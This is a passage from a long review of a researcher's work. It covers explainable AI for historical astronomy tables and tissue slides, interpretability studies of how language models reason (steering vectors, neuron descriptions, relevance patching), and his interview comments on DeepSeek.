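A model that matches the majority's choices may still judge similarity differently. Given "cat", most people chose "meow" over "rat", while every model without instruction tuning chose "rat". The strength of a model's preference for one word was also a poor predictor of how much people agreed with each other, with correlations below 0.4.

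### Astronomical tables at scale

Eberle's main result with Matteo Valleriani and other historians appeared in *Science Advances* in October 2024. In *Historical insights at scale*, Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2024) studied the Sacrobosco Collection, a set of 359 editions of astronomy textbooks printed between 1472 and 1650, totalling about 76,000 pages. The textbooks derive from a medieval introduction by Johannes de Sacrobosco, and European universities used them in a compulsory first-year course.

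The historians wanted to know what mathematical knowledge students learned and how it spread. Numerical tables are good evidence because they were the main way to express a mathematical relation before algebraic formulas became common. But 9,793 pages contain them, or about 48 million pairs of pages to compare. The same table may fill one page in one book and nine in another, and only a few specialists can tell whether two complex tables express the same thing. Nobody could label enough pairs to train a model directly on comparing pages.

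The team therefore trained a network only to recognise single digits, for which about 2,500 annotated numbers were enough. It reached 96% accuracy. Fixed calculations do the rest. For each digit $j$ the network produces a map $a_j$ of where that digit appears on the page $x$, and the next step combines two maps to find pairs of neighbouring digits:

$$a_{jk}(x) = \min\{a_j(x),\ \tau(a_k(x))\}$$

Here $\tau$ shifts the second map sideways by about the width of a digit. The minimum is high only where both maps are, so $a_{25}$ is high where a 2 stands directly before a 5. The model then counts each pair over the whole page. The number 125, for instance, adds one each to the counts for "12" and "25". Together with counts for isolated digits, this gives 110 numbers per page. The model treats pages with similar counts as similar, whatever their layout.

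On fully annotated pages, the model's counts correlated with the true counts at 0.84 for sparse tables and 0.93 for dense ones. The researchers also tested whether the method could group pages showing a table of the Sun's position in the zodiac, which printers had laid out in many ways. The groups were 90% pure, compared with 78% when the model counted single digits and 64% with features from the image classifier VGG-16.

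The team used BiLRP to check what the similarity scores were based on. Errors were a real risk because a printed "O" looks much like a zero. After the team added examples of text and drawings to the training data, the share of the digit network's activity that fell on things other than digits dropped from almost 60% to 9%. The supplement to the preprint *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2023) shows BiLRP explanations for two pages with the same table. For the new model, the relevant connections ran between matching digits, such as a "12" on each page, even when their positions differed. VGG-16 gave the two pages a comparably high similarity, but mostly because of table borders and other geometric shapes.

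The contrast with VGG-16 is useful because the similarity scores alone would not have revealed it. But a single pair of tables is too little to verify the approach, although the preprint presents it as verification. The test on the zodiac tables is stronger evidence that the model works across the collection, and BiLRP adds some evidence that it works for the right reason.

### What the tables showed

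The researchers sorted the pages into 1,500 clusters of similar tables and measured how varied each city's output was. If $p_k$ is the share of a city's tables that belong to cluster $k$, and $N_c$ is the number of tables printed there, the score is

$$-\sum_k p_k \log p_k - \log N_c$$

The first term is the entropy, which is high when a city's tables are spread over many clusters. Subtracting $\log N_c$ adjusts for the number of tables, since a city with more tables can have higher entropy. A city that never printed similar tables would score zero, and one that kept reprinting the same material would score far below zero.

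Wittenberg's output was particularly uniform, which Eberle and colleagues say was presumably due to political control over teaching after the Reformation. Frankfurt also scored low for variety, but because 13 of its 17 editions were reprints of just two. The measure can't distinguish political control from reprinting. Variety among number-heavy tables dropped sharply around 1550. The team traced this to a handful of editions by Oronce Finé, the French royal mathematician, whose publisher had commercial reasons to issue them in quick succession. The drop disappears when those editions are excluded.

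The paper describes textbooks across Europe converging on the same mathematics, which began to spread faster late in the 16th century. It identifies competition between the French royal chair of mathematics and the Jesuits' Collegio Romano as the main driver.

Ancient geographers divided the habitable world into climate zones by the length of the longest day. The traditional scheme had seven zones and reached roughly as far north as Paris, while a newer one had 24 and extended to the polar circle. The most surprising finding is that the newer table spread mainly in editions that also printed the old one. The authority of the old scheme seems to have helped the new one. The model also helped to identify a rarer version with nine zones, which extended the old scheme just far enough to include Wittenberg.

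A second case study followed two tables of the Sun's position. One covered the 16th century and first appeared in a handy form in 1543. The other, which originated in Wittenberg, gave positions for antiquity so that students could use astronomical observations in Greek and Latin texts to date the events in them.

These two tables also show a limit of the model. They contain nearly the same numbers, with one set of columns shifted by some days, so a method that counts digits regardless of position treats them as the same table. Historians had to tell them apart and work out what each was for. The preprint states that the model will never recognise the astronomical meaning of a table, and credits Valleriani and Jochen Büttner with the historical interpretation, which includes the explanations based on competition, politics and the book market. The model found the relevant pages and showed where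 and when similar ones appeared. Even this depended on reliable information about every edition, which two senior historians, two postdocs and three student assistants spent several years preparing.

### Tissue slides

Histopathology has a similar shortage of labels. A scanned tissue slide is so large that software cuts it into small patches, but the diagnosis usually applies to the whole slide. Multiple instance learning trains a model on such data. *Multi-scale Domain-adversarial Multiple-instance CNN for Cancer Subtype Classification with Unannotated Histopathological Images* (2020) describes the standard version, in which a slide is positive if at least one patch is positive and negative otherwise. This suits cancer detection, where one malignant patch is enough for a diagnosis.

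A pathologist will want to know which patches of a slide led to the result. Many models combine patches by giving each an attention weight. A heatmap of these weights can't show whether a patch counted for or against the diagnosis, because the weights are all positive. It also leaves out whatever the model does with the patches afterwards. Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* that attention-based explanations do not faithfully capture how these models make decisions.

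Eberle's work on the problem runs from *xMIL* (2024) to *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (2026). *xMIL* replaces the rule that one positive patch makes a slide positive with more general assumptions, under which patches can count for or against a result and depend on each other. It then uses LRP to trace the prediction back to the patches. Sun and colleagues instead build a model that is interpretable from the start and lets a pathologist intervene. On two widely used datasets, it classified slides about as well as the leading models, so explaining an opaque model afterwards may not always be necessary.

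## Research on how language models compute, and public statements

Since the IPAM programme in 2024, much of Eberle's work has examined what language models do with the words they rely on. Attribution identifies those words but doesn't show how the model uses them. Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) argue for studying this in *Position: We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*.

### The argument for studying algorithms

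Eberle and his co-authors define an algorithm in the usual way, as a finite set of operations that turns inputs into outputs. Small operations, which they call primitives, combine into procedures for larger problems. For example, comparing two numbers is a primitive, and a program can sort a long list by repeating it. A language model may learn such procedures in training without anyone programming them in. They might then show up in its internal activity or in the reasoning it writes out before an answer.

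The next premise is that hardly anyone knows which algorithms models have learned. Most research tries to improve performance through scale, and interpretability researchers have mostly explained isolated mechanisms. Eberle and colleagues add that scaling brings diminishing returns and high environmental costs, while brains use far less data and energy. The claim of diminishing returns looks weaker at the end of 2026, because models have kept improving quickly. But the argument doesn't depend on that claim, since a model's success at a task does not reveal how the model did it.

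They propose a research programme called AlgEval, which treats primitives as a vocabulary and their combinations as a grammar. Researchers would build a library of primitives, along with simple tasks that require them and the mechanisms that carry them out inside models. They would then study how primitives combine, and disable some of them to check that the model depends on them. A study would usually begin with a hypothesis, such as that the model uses a textbook algorithm, and test it against the model's internals.

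A case study tries this on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Each model received a prompt describing rooms that branch off from a lobby and had to answer whether a path led to a goal room. One hypothesis was breadth-first search, which checks every room one step away before going further. Another was depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying the next. If each layer performed one search step, the order of the steps should be visible from layer to layer.

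For each layer, the team took the two rooms with the most similar internal vectors as that layer's step. They compared the resulting sequence with every possible run of both algorithms, allowing gaps between matching steps. On average, only 18% of the steps matched breadth-first search and 24% matched depth-first search. The larger model didn't match either algorithm any better.

However, the final token's attention weights were significantly higher for rooms on the correct path in 14 of the smaller model's 32 layers, and higher for the wrong path in only three. Attention to the goal room peaked in layers 13 and 14. Eberle and his co-authors infer that the model gradually shifts its attention towards the correct path without an exhaustive search.

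The mismatch rules out only a specific hypothesis, that each layer takes one step and that this step appears as the most similar pair of rooms. The model could still be spreading a search over its layers in some other way. The alternative account is even more tentative, because it is based on observing attention without changing it to see whether the answer changes.

### Whose concepts?

In the position paper, Eberle and his co-authors argue that it is better to state hypotheses and test them, because nobody can interpret data with an "innocent eye". Some interpretability researchers prefer to study a model's circuits without prior hypotheses. The paper also responds to those who would have AI systems explain other AI systems. It argues that designing rigorous tests probably takes reasoning skills beyond the models of early 2025, a judgement that may already be out of date.

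In *Position: We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, a paper at the same conference, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that humans and machines have different concepts, and that people will need new words for the machines' concepts. They were not replying to AlgEval, but their premise leads to a harder objection to it. If models solve problems in ways that computer science has no name for, hypotheses from textbooks will keep failing, much as breadth-first and depth-first search did here, and the failures will not reveal what the models do instead.

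AlgEval partly answers this, because it also allows primitives that researchers first observe in a model and name later. Eberle's next project with Ida Momennejad and Thomas McGee, *AlgoTrace*, moves toward this approach.

### Finding and injecting reasoning steps

Samuel Lippl and colleagues mainly studied Phi-4, a Microsoft language model, and Phi-4-Reasoning, a version with further training on reasoning. Momennejad works at Microsoft, and Lippl and McGee did most of their work as interns there. The main task was the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. The other tasks were logic puzzles, competition mathematics and finding paths through a graph.

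As Phi-4 processes a written solution, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. The team recorded these numbers at layer 17 and sorted them into 50 clusters by similarity. They labeled the clusters by reading the tokens in context, and also had GPT-4o label samples of the tokens. The two sets of labels agreed well. For example, one cluster was associated with choosing the nearest city, and another with checks and corrections.

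A label is only a guess about what a cluster does, so the team tested the guesses by intervention. They averaged the output of 35 attention heads, about 2% of the total, over all the tokens in a cluster. This gave one vector $v$ per cluster, which they added to the residual stream $h$ while the model was writing:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the label is right, the model should do more of what the label describes. The table shows changes from normal behaviour on the salesperson problem. A negative number in the last two columns means the step came earlier.

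| Injected vector | Share of nearest-city routes | Number of different routes | First distance calculation | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose nearest city | +56.1% | +72.0% | −73.6% | −4.5% |
| Generate a route | +4.8% | +143.9% | −76.0% | +18.4% |
| Compute a distance | +22.2% | +36.5% | −86.5% | −47.4% |
| Give final answer | +23.2% | +34.8% | −29.8% | −81.5% |

In each column, the matching vector has the largest effect. But the vectors are not very selective, since all four led the model to produce more routes and calculate a distance sooner. Each figure is also a best case, the largest effect across all the strengths and layers the team tried. The figures measure what the model did, not whether it found a shorter route.

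One cluster was active mostly on tokens that gave the total length of a route. The model often checked its work after those tokens, so the team suspected that the cluster triggered the checking. The tokens alone suggested that it merely stored a result, but injecting its vector made words of comparison about twelve times as frequent and words of verification more than seven times as frequent.

Lippl and colleagues also tested whether vectors from different tasks can be added together. They took one vector from a task about finding the last point on a path and another from a task about choosing the point with the higher reward. Llama 3 8B could solve a combination of the two tasks when the prompt contained worked examples, but not without them. When the researchers injected the sum of the two vectors, the model did nearly as well without examples as with them. The same method worked for some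 of the Phi and Qwen models and failed for others. The evidence so far therefore supports the abstract's "geometric logic in activation space" only for certain models, and Lippl and colleagues suggest that different models may combine operations differently.

The evidence that primitives carry over between tasks is better. The team extracted vectors for "first point" and "last point" from a simple exercise and injected them into Phi-4 as it worked on the salesperson problem, just after a route appeared in its output. Each vector significantly increased mentions of the matching city and had no detectable effect on mentions of the other.

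The clusters also show what the extra training changed. Phi-4's solutions fell into two groups: in one, the model tried routes by brute force, and in the other, it guessed at random and stopped. Phi-4-Reasoning's solutions were much more uniform. It used the nearest-city rule more often and spent more of its text verifying, recalling the instructions and planning the answer. This is good evidence that training changed which primitives the model uses, but weaker evidence for the paper's further claim that the model got better at combining them.

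### Several descriptions for one neuron

*AlgoTrace* labels patterns spread over many neurons. Individual neurons are hard to label because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Most automatic methods give each neuron a single description. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025), with Eberle as last author, presents a method that gives each neuron five descriptions.

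PRISM runs a large collection of web text through a model and picks 1,000 excerpts from the 1% that activate a given neuron most strongly. It sorts these into five clusters by meaning. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then reads the 20 excerpts in each cluster that activate the neuron most and writes a short description of what they share. If the five descriptions are very similar, the neuron probably has one meaning. PRISM linked one neuron in GPT-2 XL to quantities, personal experiences and the articles "a" and "an", although OpenAI had labelled it as possibly having a single meaning.

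To test a description, the team generated new texts about the described concept and measured whether the neuron responded more strongly to them than to ordinary text. The score is the probability that a text about the concept activates the neuron more strongly than an ordinary text does, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The team tested both ordinary neurons and features from sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to separate a model's mixed activity into units with clearer meanings. They compared their method with GPT-Explain on GPT-2 XL and with Output-Centric on the other three models.

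| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 small, sparse features | Gemma, sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Rival, single description | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the top row, but it compares the best of five attempts with a rival's only attempt, which favours PRISM. In one of their own checks, they gave the GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons. The average score fell to 0.52, about chance, but the best of five still scored 0.65, as high as GPT-Explain's genuine descriptions. PRISM's best descriptions scored 0.85, well above this level, so they do contain real information about GPT-2 XL.

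The average is the fairer comparison. On GPT-2 XL, PRISM's five descriptions of a neuron are on average about as accurate as the rival method's single description, with the advantage that they cover more of what the neuron responds to. For the other models, the average is near chance or below it.

The comparison with human judgement involved only one co-author and six features. The co-author labelled the clusters for each feature and rated how varied they were, without seeing PRISM's descriptions. The ratings correlated highly with PRISM's scores. Kopf and colleagues note that descriptions in words may miss algorithmic concepts, which would limit PRISM's use for AlgEval.

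### Estimating what a replacement would do

Researchers use activation patching to test whether a neuron matters for a particular answer, which they can't tell just from knowing what activates it. They run the model on two slightly different prompts, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measure how much the output changes. This gives direct causal evidence, but each component needs its own run, and a large model has many components.

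Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2022, estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. If an activation is 2 under the first prompt and 5 under the second, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole model. But gradients in deep networks are noisy, and LayerNorm distorts them, as Ali and colleagues had described.

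Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. Nanda is a co-author, so the comparison does not come from a rival camp. In LRP, a component's relevance is its activation times a coefficient $\rho$, which collects everything that the propagation rules pass down from above. Relevance patching uses the same coefficient for the change in activation:

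$$\hat{c}(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{original}})\big)^\top \rho$$

Here $n(x)$ is the activation of component $n$ on prompt $x$. The cost is the same as for attribution patching.

The main test used sentences such as "Then, Anna and Ben went to the shop. Anna gave a book to", which should continue with "Ben". In the second prompt of each pair, the two people swapped roles. The team used 100 pairs and measured how well each method's estimates correlated with the actual results of activation patching. Each cell gives the correlation for attribution patching first and relevance patching second.

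| Model | Neuron layers | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 |

Across the eight models tested, relevance patching was better in 23 of 24 comparisons, and the exception, attention in GPT-2 small, was close. For the neuron layers of GPT-2 large, it improved the estimate from useless to very good. The result for Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, is less encouraging. Its correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62, and an estimate that takes little compute is most useful for large models.

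The experiments used the LayerNorm rule, which had also accounted for most of the improvement in the 2022 benchmark, but not the 2022 rule that holds attention weights constant. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that better rules for attention might help further.

They also looked for circuits, small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. The behaviour here was matching verbs to singular or plural subjects in Pythia-70M, a very small model. When the team replaced everything else with average values, about 100 sparse features were enough to keep most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 ordinary neurons preserved only half. Circuits from relevance patching did about as well as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps of computation for each estimate.

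Both tests involve a single predicted word and a ready-made pair of prompts. Neither condition holds when a model writes freely, as in the solutions that *AlgoTrace* analyses.

### Public statements

All of these methods need access to a model's internals, which is the background to Eberle's comments on the Chinese company DeepSeek in February 2025. He made them in *Expert Opinions on the Recent Success of DeepSeek*, a BIFOLD interview with him and two other TU Berlin researchers, Vera Schmitt and Nils Feldhus, who answered jointly.

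Eberle valued DeepSeek mainly as an open model with advanced reasoning abilities, which could help researchers learn how language models solve complex tasks. He also praised the company for publishing detailed technical reports that include negative results. By contrast, outsiders can access only ChatGPT's interface. But as far as he knew, neither DeepSeek nor OpenAI published its training code or specific datasets.

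Eberle was "a bit surprised" by how strongly the market and media reacted, since DeepSeek's previous model had already done well. He called the new one an impressive technical achievement, but saw it as part of a longer run of successful open models. He said Europe was concentrating on trustworthy and transparent methods and seemed to be specialising in applications such as medicine and law. In the interview, Schmitt and Feldhus criticised the EU for focusing on regulation and investing too little.

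Only Eberle answered the question about Chinese censorship. He said that developers usually impose such restrictions after training, as a filter on unwanted output, so he would not expect an unrestricted model to be better in all areas. Removing large amounts of data before training, however, could weaken a model's ability to generalise.

Eberle does not appear to have made any individual public statement on AI risk, safety or regulation.
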